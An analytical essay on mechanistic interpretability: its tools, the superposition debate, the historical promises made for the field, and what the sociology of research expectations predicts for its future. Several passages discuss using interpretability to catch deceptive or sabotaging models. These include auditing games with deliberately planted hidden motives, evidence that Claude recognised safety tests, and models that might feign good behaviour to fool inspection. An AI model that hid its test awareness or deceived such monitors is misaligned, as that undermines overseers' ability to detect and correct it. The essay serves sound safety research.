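# How the Promises Made for Mechanistic Interpretability Have Shifted, and What That Predicts

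## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it might help safety

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside a neural network to explain its behaviour. Engineers create a modern AI model by designing a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. They do not write the rules the model follows, and they can train it without knowing how it reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers work backwards from the finished model to find out. They started with image classifiers in the late 2010s and later turned to language models. Many of them hope that examining a model's computations will expose dangers, above all deception, that its outputs do not reveal.

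### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with each input, and they come without labels for what they represent.

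In *Zoom In*, an essay from the AI company OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers could supply the labels. The team had spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, and reported finding neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, to floppy ears or to wheels. A pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept is called a feature. To test the curve detectors, the team rotated an image and found that one detector gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next angle started. They also set a group of weights by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

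A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of computation. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. When researchers know what both ends of a connection represent, they can interpret the weight between them. They can then test their explanation of a circuit by editing its weights, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the result.

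### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three had in common. Such neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can consider separately.

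The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose each feature is a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activations are a sum, *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …, where each *x* is the strength of a feature and each *w* is its direction. To recover the first feature, a later layer measures how far the sum points along *w*₁. This measurement is exact if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* such directions. It has room for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, but using them causes interference, because each feature that is present adds a small error to the measurements of several others.

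*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this trade-off in small networks. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers as about 0.31 of its neighbour, little enough for the network to filter out. Sharing dimensions works better when features are rare, because two features that each appear in a tenth of inputs coincide in only a hundredth of them. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons computed a simple function on more than 40 features, so superposition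 can support calculation as well as storage.

These results show that networks can use superposition, but not whether large commercial models use it extensively. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would carry over. Cammarata, who worked on the original example, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that he and his co-authors misread the InceptionV1 evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons, supposedly for later layers to extract again, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He blames most of the muddle on flaws in the network's architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same training data and model size, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

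A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a language model from the Qwen family. Most of its neurons had one dominant role, and short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether they would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the comparison passages were random text, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. The results also depend heavily on what counts as one role and how many weak activations the researcher ignores. The Information covered the work in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and the dispute is unresolved. In the years after 2020, most of the field nevertheless assumed that neurons mixed several roles, and this belief shaped its tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general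 theory of deep learning, still presents superposition as the way to understand polysemantic neurons.

### Three tools

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary. The dictionary may have many times more features than the original layer has neurons, but only a handful are active on any given input. A person or another AI model then names a feature after looking at the passages that activate it. Researchers go on to study the rewritten activations, whose value depends on how faithful they are to the originals.

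A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on activations to detect one property. For example, a researcher collects activations from honest and dishonest answers and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute to run, but someone has to choose the property and label examples first. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

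Steering addresses that last gap. Researchers change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. If subtracting a supposed "refusal" direction makes the model answer questions it otherwise declines, the direction has some causal influence on refusing, though it may have other effects too.

### From image models to readouts in plain language

In 2018, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began tracing how the weights of image models implement their neurons. He presented the ideas in a 2019 talk and published *Zoom In* with his colleagues in March 2020. *Zoom In* compared the work to early microscopy and proposed that features and circuits would recur across different networks, though it called its evidence for this recurrence anecdotal.

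At Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, Olah then led a group that studied transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the group first looked for general principles in transformers with two layers or fewer. Researchers then responded to superposition in two ways: some tried to extract the features that networks mix together, and others tried to design networks that would not mix them.

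Extracting features became the main line of research in 2023, when Anthropic trained a feature dictionary on a one-layer language model. The model's own neurons seemed impossible to interpret at the time, and Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the company's interpretability rubric. Dictionaries for much larger models followed, and by 2025 Anthropic was using dictionary features to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model already on sale to the public. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 called them a valuable tool and described an extension of them.

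The newest tools are designed to produce output that needs less expert interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first supplies an activation, the second describes it in writing, and the third tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, but these can still be false. Anthropic found descriptions that contained invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of October 2026 reported a more reliable version.

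### Finding, explaining and assuring

Researchers who say that interpretability will make AI safer may mean that it will help people find unknown problems, explain problems they have already seen, or gain assurance that no serious problem exists. These uses require very different amounts of understanding.

Finding problems requires the least, because an investigator needs only one true lead and can tolerate false ones if there is another way to check them. Anthropic applied its written descriptions to safety tests in which Claude gave no outward sign of recognising a test. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised the test 16 per cent of the time. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in real conversations. Anthropic did not have to map the model to obtain this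 result, and the low figure for real conversations is some reassurance that the method was not just reporting test recognition everywhere.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators look for a flaw that others deliberately trained into a model. The model had a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new tool, compared with less than 3 per cent without it. This is a real gain for finding flaws, because an auditor can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

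An explanation has to meet a stricter standard, since it must identify what causes the behaviour and rule out rival accounts. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 out of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The model might have stopped identifying the right answer, or something might have kept it from using that answer. The researchers traced the drop to features for harm and for refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Subtracting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

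That is good causal evidence, although Anthropic presented the work as preliminary and the last seven points remain unexplained. It is also local, in that the researchers needed a nearly complete account of one behaviour but could ignore the rest of the model. Sometimes a less complete account is enough. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied to English questions in other languages, the written descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible, which was sufficient for practical purposes.

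Assurance is different because it is a claim about everything in the model. Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive, and they thought the most promising route was to list all of its features. A full list would let one begin to argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, but an incomplete list would not, because the dangerous feature may be missing from it. The auditing game shows that a failed search provides little reassurance. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and uses a method that detects such flaws 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability of a flaw only to 46 per cent.

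In safety engineering, such assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for models capable of serious sabotage, one of which rested on mechanistic interpretability. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* quotes the accompanying admission that none of the three "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

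*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* describes a difficulty with Grosse's proposal to monitor features such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and to withdraw the model if they activate more than a handful of times. Such features must therefore almost never activate in normal use. But the automatic methods for naming a feature work from examples of it activating, so researchers have the fewest examples of the features that matter most to the argument. Superposition, if it is common in large models, makes this worse, because rare features are the most likely to overlap with others.

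Interpretability could still contribute to a safety case without being its main basis. Grosse's other two sketches relied on controlling what a model can do and on analysing the incentives that training creates, and a partial understanding of the model's internals could strengthen either. This role would be more modest than the one Elhage and colleagues had in mind.

### Why a change of goal is informative

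Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete or nearly complete account of a model's mechanisms, and it is the version that could in principle deliver assurance. Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever understanding is available to solve a specific safety problem, and judges the work by measured results. It mostly helps with finding and explaining. Two leading teams have moved from the ambitious approach towards the pragmatic one. Google DeepMind's team described its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's team announced its own in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Others have not followed, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal. How will the two teams' shift affect the field's research agendas, funding and credibility?

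For a forecaster, a reduced goal is better evidence than the original one was. Announcing a bold aim is easy and may attract recruits and money. Giving it up is awkward, and the people who do so have usually seen failed attempts that were never published. However, a team can also reduce its goal for reasons other than difficulty. Lindsey's reasons include new demands on the team. Recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which weakens black-box methods (those that use only a model's inputs and outputs) and makes white-box methods, which read its internals, more urgent. That pressure might have changed the team's goal even if complete understanding had been on schedule. If the ambitious goal proved too hard, we would expect other groups to drop it too, but if it was only less urgent, it could return once the pressure eases. Other fields cut their goals before interpretability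 did, and what happened to them afterward provides a starting estimate that doesn't depend on the researchers' own hopes.

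## How promises steer a research field

The consequences of giving up a goal depend partly on the effects it has already had. A bold goal can attract people and money, lead funders to wait years for results, and guide newcomers' choice of problems, all before anyone knows whether it is achievable. Sociologists have studied these effects since the early 1990s, in work they call the sociology of expectations. An expectation in this sense is a public statement about what a technology will do, treated as something that changes behaviour now. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend looking at the future rather than into it, which means asking who makes a forecast, who acts on it and what follows, and setting aside whether it is right. A journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, outlined the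 field.

People act on promises about a new technology because they have little else to go on. Nobody yet knows how well it will perform, who will use it or how anyone will pay for it. Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, argue that shared expectations then help organizations coordinate, as standards, settled professional roles and markets do in older industries. A firm, a university laboratory and a ministry that expect the same thing can plan around one another without a formal agreement.

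### From a promise to a list of tasks

The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. Once a promise is accepted, it becomes a list of tasks that researchers are expected to complete. This promise-requirement cycle happens at several connected levels, from the plans of a single laboratory to a whole culture's faith in technical progress. The thesis illustrates it with the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

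In *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), Harro van Lente and Arie Rip traced how people in the Netherlands came to treat membranes, whose uses had developed separately, as one technology with one future. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes to take salt out of seawater, doctors use them to clean the blood of patients with kidney failure, and dairies use them to concentrate whey.

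The cycle starts when someone promises to solve a problem. For membranes, the problem was that energy had become expensive in the 1970s, and membranes can often separate liquids with less energy than boiling takes. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, summarises this step as "You have a problem and I have the solution". The more urgent and widely recognised the problem, the more attractive the promise. Advocates usually have to criticise the alternatives as well. Molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops, for example, presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology that could produce no further improvements.

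Other people then have to take a position, even if they doubt the promise. A company that ignores membranes may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and a chemist who already works on thin films can start calling that work membrane research. Konrad and Ruef list several reasons people go along with a promise: belief in the technology's potential, adaptation to what looks inevitable, the chance to benefit from other people's efforts without contributing, and image. Only the first involves thinking the promise is true. A crowded field is therefore weaker evidence for its promise than it seems, because many of those who joined may have been responding to each other.

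Once enough people have taken positions, the promise becomes an agenda. If membranes are to clean industrial waste water, somebody has to make membranes that do not clog and work out how to manufacture them cheaply. In the 1980s the Dutch government set up a national research programme for membranes. Problems that researchers had been free to ignore now appeared in calls for proposals, and anyone who wanted to leave them out had to explain why. Joly describes the same sequence, in which several options narrow to one promise and that promise becomes a necessity. Some of the narrowing is permanent, because an approach that nobody supports early on may never become good enough to compete.

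Funders next protect the work from early tests. This is sensible, because a young technology nearly always loses to a mature one in a direct comparison. Joly accepts that new options need nurturing and that demands for quick returns would kill them. But this also protects the original promise from being tested. Researchers report on the tasks in the agenda, such as a membrane with a better flow rate, and a reviewer can approve every report without asking whether the tasks together would achieve what the advocates first promised.

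Eventually results arrive that bear on the promise, and its supporters declare success, revise the promise by moving the date or narrowing the claim, or drop it. By the end of the period that van Lente and Rip studied, "membrane technology", which had begun as rhetoric, was the name of a real field with researchers and budgets. Because membrane technology did well, we can learn much more from the case about how a promise builds a field than about how a field copes when the promise fails.

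The cycle fits interpretability reasonably well. For example, Elhage and colleagues' hope of listing every feature in a model gave later researchers three goals: larger dictionaries, more faithful reconstructions and automatic ways to name features. Progress on any of these could look like progress towards assurance, even if researchers were no closer to a complete list.

### Projects, technologies and whole problem areas

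A failed promise does not always damage the larger promises around it. Konrad and Ruef, who studied fuel cells that heat and power buildings, sort expectations by scope. A specific expectation concerns one product or project, such as a manufacturer's trial of a home heating unit. A generalised expectation concerns a type of technology, such as fuel cell heating. Frames sit above both and are the broad scenarios that justify caring about the technology, such as protecting the climate or securing the energy supply.

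This distinction helped Konrad and Ruef explain why development work on these fuel cells continued after the press and the industry had lowered their hopes. They gave two reasons, which they presented as preliminary results. The generalised expectations had fallen but the frames had not, so the work still had a justification. The years of enthusiasm had also created associations, research networks and public funding schemes that remained after the publicity faded. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, reached a compatible conclusion about hydrogen. They found that disappointment mostly affected places that had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments.

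In interpretability, a specific expectation might be that a particular sparse autoencoder will find the important features in a particular model. The generalised expectation is that researchers can completely reverse-engineer a network. The frame is that people should not have to trust a powerful AI system based on its outputs alone. Two leading teams have lowered the generalised expectation, but neither has challenged the frame, and Lindsey's announcement describes reading models' internals as more urgent than before.

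Joly adds a reason why frames last. A promise has to be legitimate, so that people accept giving up other options for it, and credible, so that they believe it can come true. People mostly judge legitimacy by the broad promise and credibility by particular projects. Broad promises are also hard to test directly. A trial can show that a given gene therapy does not work, but it is hard to think of one that would show that biotechnology will not improve health.

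The levels do affect each other, however. Joly reports that gene therapy's failure led academics and the American drug regulator to re-examine the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Joly also argues that a promise cannot survive opposition for long without the support of the specialists closest to it. In interpretability, the doubts about complete understanding have come from such specialists, who are harder to ignore than critics from outside the field.

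The name of a field belongs to the broadest level. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, studied labels such as "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research", which gather many kinds of work under one promise. Such a label brings in money for new fields, which can then become productive in their own right, but it also puts them under pressure to show they are relevant to what the label promised. For example, a physicist who accepts nanotechnology money to study surfaces will eventually have to discuss applications.

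An umbrella term is useful to a field that is changing direction, because it is vague enough to cover both the old work and the new. Researchers can keep their conferences, job titles and funding while their work changes. But outsiders may hear the old name and assume that the goal has not changed.

### Makers, users and outsiders

How much people believe a promise about a technology depends on how close they are to its development. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied nuclear missile guidance, described the certainty trough, a pattern in which users committed to a technology doubt it less than either its makers or outsiders do. The name refers to the dip at the users' position on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory. Brown and Michael explain that makers know how much judgement and luck went into each result, while outsiders have moral, economic or political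 objections, or a rival technology to defend. Users, they say, see only the finished result and have already committed themselves to the technology.

Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, new genetic methods seemed likely to stop the human immune system from destroying a pig's organ, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator recalled in an interview that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". The regulator's committee outlasted that expectation but still reflected it. It included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because its founders had been thinking of kidneys and hearts rather than cells for the brain.

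Scientists do not always sound like doubtful makers, and Brown and Michael explain this by separating two roles. A scientist who is raising money uses the laboratory's results much as a customer does, and speaks with a customer's confidence. The same person may have many doubts while doing the research, and need not feel any contradiction. Someone's funding pitch can therefore sound confident while their technical appendix sounds doubtful, so the audience of a statement matters as much as its date to anyone trying to measure belief in a field.

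The trough also narrows with time, as more people see the problems. Some users may even become more sceptical than the makers. In Brown's *Hope Against Hype* (2003), people with Parkinson's disease described how friends kept asking them about the latest breakthrough, which would then disappear. They followed the research closely and had learned from experience to discount it. The certainty trough may therefore describe users in their first round of promises better than users who have been through several.

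People use memories of past promises to argue about the next technology. Brown and Michael call this "prospecting retrospects" and distinguish it from "retrospecting prospects", which means remembering what people once expected. Their interviewees broadly agreed that early optimism about xenotransplantation had run into obstacles, but disagreed over whether the same would happen with stem cells, then the new hope. A kidney surgeon thought it would not, arguing that putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology and growing human cells does not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", because the pressure to exaggerate to raise money was the same.

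Brown and Michael think the difference comes from closeness to primary research, and that people further from it find it easier to believe the next attempt will work. That is plausible, but they call their evidence a small snapshot, and the surgeon had done immunological work on xenotransplantation. They also observe, more usefully, that neither recollection was neutral. Saying that a field should have learned its lesson makes the next promise harder to believe, and saying that the last failure was a special case makes it easier. People also tend to revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. Dated documents are therefore better evidence for a history of interpretability's promises than researchers' recollections.

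### Peaks and disappointments

The best-known pattern in this literature is the hype-disappointment cycle. A project description from FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, defines it as a cycle in which expectations become widely accepted and keep rising, then break down rather suddenly. The suddenness needs explaining, since technical problems usually build up slowly.

Brown's explanation draws on van Lente. Advocates have to exaggerate a little at the start because they are competing for attention with people who also exaggerate. As problems appear, they need more optimism to hold their supporters together, so their public claims can become more confident even as they privately grow less sure. Eventually the optimism becomes too hard to sustain and the public story collapses, often with a round of blame. British xenotransplantation collapsed in this way when the drug company Novartis withdrew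 its funding from Imutran, the leading firm, almost overnight, as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Brown calls the groups that form around a hope "communities of promise", and observes that they tend to break up and re-form around newer fields with no record of disappointment. Patients, investors and public bodies often bear the losses.

This mechanism depends on a gap between what advocates know and what they say. It should be weaker in a field whose leading teams publish their own failures, because supporters learn about them a few at a time. If so, interpretability is more likely to adjust gradually than to crash, though the argument is weaker if companies withhold results.

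The consulting firm Gartner turned the pattern into a product, the Hype Cycle, which it offers clients as a view of how a technology will evolve. The curve plots a technology's visibility over time. It climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises again more slowly as the technology proves itself. Managers are supposed to find their technology on the curve and time their investment accordingly.

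The curve has serious problems as a forecasting tool. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for evidence of it in Gartner's own records of technologies and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. The curve may not have a standard shape. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), a comparison of hybrid and fuel cell cars, found that the shape depends on the technology. Fuel cell cars need a new network of filling stations, and supporters of innovations that depend on new infrastructure have a strong incentive to raise expectations.

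The simple story of optimism followed by disappointment is also circular, as Brown and Michael point out. People judge that a technology is at an early stage because expectations are high, and then explain the high expectations by saying that it is at an early stage. A forecaster who places interpretability in the trough today has the same difficulty. The curve shows a recovery after the trough for every technology, so it can't help the forecaster distinguish a temporary trough from a decline that does not end.

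Joly objects to treating disillusionment as a natural phase because then nobody has to answer for having promised too much, and people learn little from the promises that failed. Joly would rather investigate particular failures, because they can show which assumptions were wrong.

*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that some kinds of organisation within the field were more sensitive than others to swings in expectation. In *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, a talk on the same period, Bakker and Budde reported that hydrogen researchers found private money especially hard to get after expectations fell. Average funding for a field can therefore hide a sharp fall in one part of it and steady funding in another.

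### Weaknesses of the theory

Most of this evidence comes from case studies written after the event, when a researcher who knows the outcome can nearly always find a promise that seems to have led to it. Sociologists also usually study a technology only after it has attracted a good deal of attention, and some of the most detailed studies concern technologies that survived, such as membranes and fuel cells. Fields that shrank quietly after missing their goals are likely to be left out, so an estimate of the chance of survival based on the published cases would probably be too high.

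The theory is also hard to contradict, because a promise fits the cycle whether its supporters repair it or drop it. Few of the studies predict which will happen, and fewer say when. This is partly deliberate. Brown and Michael describe a founding collection of essays in the field, *Contested Futures*, whose contributors declined to make predictions because they wanted to study forecasting rather than take part in it. That was a reasonable choice, but it means that nobody has tracked how well the theory predicts outcomes.

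Another difficulty is that expectations only partly explain how a field develops. Sociologists of expectations accept that cells, genes and materials may not behave as promised, but their theory does little to predict when this will happen. Transplanted pig organs failed for immunological reasons that no study of rhetoric would have revealed. Whether interpretability keeps its funding may depend more on whether the new tools catch a dangerous model than on how anyone describes them.

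Interpretability also differs from the standard cases in two ways that could matter. In xenotransplantation, the developers worked in laboratories and the eventual users were hospitals and patients. At an AI company, the people who build an interpretability tool may share an office with the people who rely on it for a safety decision, which gives users an unusually good view of the tool's problems. A few companies also fund and conduct much of the research themselves, so a single budget decision could change the field's direction in a way that took years elsewhere.

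Finally, some of the theory's predictions are also common sense, so their success is weak evidence for it. For example, scientists who find a problem too hard will usually try an easier one. Suppose the theory makes an outcome 90 per cent likely, and ordinary learning from failure makes it 80 per cent likely. Observing the outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by only 90/80, or 1.125. Stronger evidence would come from outcomes that the theory predicts and ordinary learning does not, such as a field keeping its name after changing its work, or funding continuing for a while after the reason for it has gone.

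### Five predictions for interpretability

The predictions below are inferences from this literature and do not appear in it. Each covers the period to the end of 2028, and the probabilities are rough judgements.

1. Groups that give up on complete understanding will replace it with a narrower goal that they can reach sooner (90 per cent). A promise creates jobs and duties, and these need a new justification when it fails. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have already made this move, so only later cases can test the prediction, and common sense would expect it too. It fails if most of the groups that drop the goal after December 2026 close or leave the subject without announcing another interpretability goal.

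2. The name "mechanistic interpretability" will stretch to cover the new work (80 per cent). It already attracts students and grants, and researchers who switch to probes or plain-language readouts have every reason to keep it, even where their tools explain no mechanism. If the main conferences and funders instead adopt a separate name for pragmatic work and reserve the old one for tracing computations, the prediction is wrong.

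3. Money will move between groups and methods before the field's total funding falls (70 per cent). Posts, programmes and multi-year grants hold the total up for a while, and funders can change what they pay for without leaving the field. Imutran is the warning here, since a field that depends on a few companies can lose its money very quickly. A fall of more than a fifth in total annual spending, with no earlier shift in who receives it, would count against the prediction.

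4. When results disappoint, most of the blame will fall on a method rather than on the field (75 per cent). Sparse autoencoders are the obvious candidate, because people can criticise them without questioning the need to look inside models. Gene therapy is the main reason for caution, since its troubles did spread to the broader promise of biotechnology. The prediction fails if two or more major laboratories or funders close their interpretability programmes and publicly give the failure of the whole approach as the reason.

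5. The people who build interpretability tools will voice serious doubts about them in public before the people who rely on them do (65 per cent). Users here means safety reviewers, company policy staff and regulators, and criticism from rival researchers does not count either way. Anthropic's own report that its written descriptions contain invented details is an early instance. The probability is lower than the others because users inside AI companies sit so close to the makers, and because users who have lived through earlier disappointments may start out sceptical. To test it, one would take the major methods introduced since 2025 and compare the dates of the first published doubts on each side. If users came first for at least half of them, the prediction is wrong.

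## What was promised, 2019 to April 2025

People can easily misremember a statement that interpretability might catch a deceptive AI as a promise that it would. Separating four kinds of claim makes it easier to judge what researchers and companies said. A hope is an outcome the speaker wants and considers possible. A goal is an outcome the speaker is working towards, with or without a deadline. A prediction says that something is likely, and a commitment is a promise to act. Hopes are very hard to disprove, so a field that mostly expressed hopes may deserve less blame than its reputation suggests.

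### A program as long as Linux

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, gave the first detailed account of Olah's views on safety in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), based on their discussions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, replied that the account was pretty accurate.

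Hubinger's post lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing, in which developers would inspect a model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, throw it out and try again. Olah's team was practising with an early auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

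The second was deliberate design, in which engineers improve models by understanding them instead of by trial and error. The third was to train models on how they reach their answers as well as on the answers, although a model might then learn only to appear sound when inspected with interpretability tools. The last was "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to make predictions and read what it had learned from its internals, without ever letting it act. Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with AI systems that act.

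These uses need a great deal of understanding, and Olah was unusual among safety researchers in thinking that much understanding possible. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what "faithful" meant and what the earliest meaningful test would be. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed as a working definition that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. Few later claims came with such a clear test. Goh added that the team did not want approximations and was already trying to meet this standard on a fairly sophisticated image model.

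Olah also thought models would become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level, because weak models lack the capacity to form clear concepts and rely on muddled ones. His evidence was that better image classifiers had clearer concepts than older ones. Beyond human level, he thought, models' concepts might stay clear but become alien to us.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was not persuaded. Filan thought the best argument against the research was that it might be too hard, and that the post did little to answer this objection. A concept can be easy to grasp but hard to recover from the machinery that implements it. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to read human concepts from the wiring of a brain. Filan also tested the microscope idea against the case of Go. Players had had access to superhuman programs for a couple of years and had learned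 a lot from the programs' moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside them.

Ben Pace, another commenter, said that even with readable code, it is typically very hard to secure a system that was not built with security in mind. If he is right, Olah's project could succeed completely and still leave most of the safety work to do.

Olah accepted that the research might stall on larger models or models that plan. But he pointed out that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on image models, and he worried that critics were changing their standards for success. He also admitted to being "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". This matters for forecasting because researchers who enjoy a puzzle for its own sake may keep working on it after the practical case has weakened.

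### "If this were possible"

The technical papers that followed were more cautious. *Zoom In* (2020) made no promise about safety. Olah and colleagues called their three claims, about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks, deliberately speculative. They compared these claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right about two and badly wrong about the third, that cells form like crystals. At its most ambitious, the essay suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about its circuits.

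Safety became an explicit motive when the work moved to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their task to recovering source code from a finished program. "If this were possible", they wrote, it might help people explain current safety problems, find new ones and perhaps even anticipate problems in models not yet built. According to a less formal summary that accompanied the paper, quoted in the forum post *Transformer Circuits*, the team was going to try to turn language models into programs that people understand.

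The team studied models with at most two layers, while GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96. The team also left out the layers of ordinary neurons, which make up about half the layers of a normal transformer, because it had made much less progress in understanding them. It called this omission a major weakness and said it remained "a very long way" from fully reverse-engineering large models.

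*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out a subtler hope for listing every feature than later summaries suggest. A complete list would probably not show that a model has no feature for deception, since any model that understands people needs some concept of deceit. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that choose what the model tells its user. Supporting that claim would require tracing what each relevant feature does, as well as listing the features. The paper proposed several ways to get the list but warned that all of them looked very difficult for serious networks.

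### A big, risky bet

Anthropic explained its research strategy to the public in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and hoped that the research might eventually allow something like a code review of a model, which would "either identify unsafe aspects or else provide strong guarantees of safety". Finding problems and providing assurance are separate hopes.

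Anthropic's argument for the bet supposed that its other methods would succeed. Its models would then appear safe even in very hard tests, including tests designed to tempt them into misbehaving. But a model could pass either because it was safe or because it was clever enough to pretend to be. Anthropic thought that telling these apart was "nearly impossible" with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

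This was a bigger promise than Hubinger's. The 2019 case for auditing depended on the model not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. A model that feigns good behavior on ordinary tests may be unable to fool those tools, so the two positions are compatible. Still, deception, the hardest case, had gone from an exception to the main reason for doing the work.

Anthropic also hedged. It listed interpretability as one of six research directions, and suggested that another, using AI to help supervise AI, might be the most promising way to train systems beyond human ability. Interpretability was its best bet only if safety turned out to be fairly hard but not hopeless. It also promised to change direction if other work looked more promising. That is the only real commitment among the main claims of these years, and it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic broke its word when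 it later changed its priorities, because it had said it would do so if the evidence changed.

Stephen Casper had published a broad critique the month before in a series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that people should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers solve practical problems, such as finding a flaw that someone has planted in a network. By that standard, he thought, mechanistic work had relied too heavily on small models and selected examples and had produced few competitive tools. His critique means that each new explanation of a small circuit was weak evidence that a code review was coming, though it doesn't show that one is impossible. Researchers doing pragmatic interpretability later adopted a similar standard.

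In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (May 2023) set the most ambitious goal, which was to be able to say that a model "will never lie" or will never manipulate people. He described this as a north star and gave it "a significant chance of not working". He explained that it is so hard because machine learning normally measures average performance on a sample of inputs, while "never" covers every possible input, including kinds that nobody has tried.

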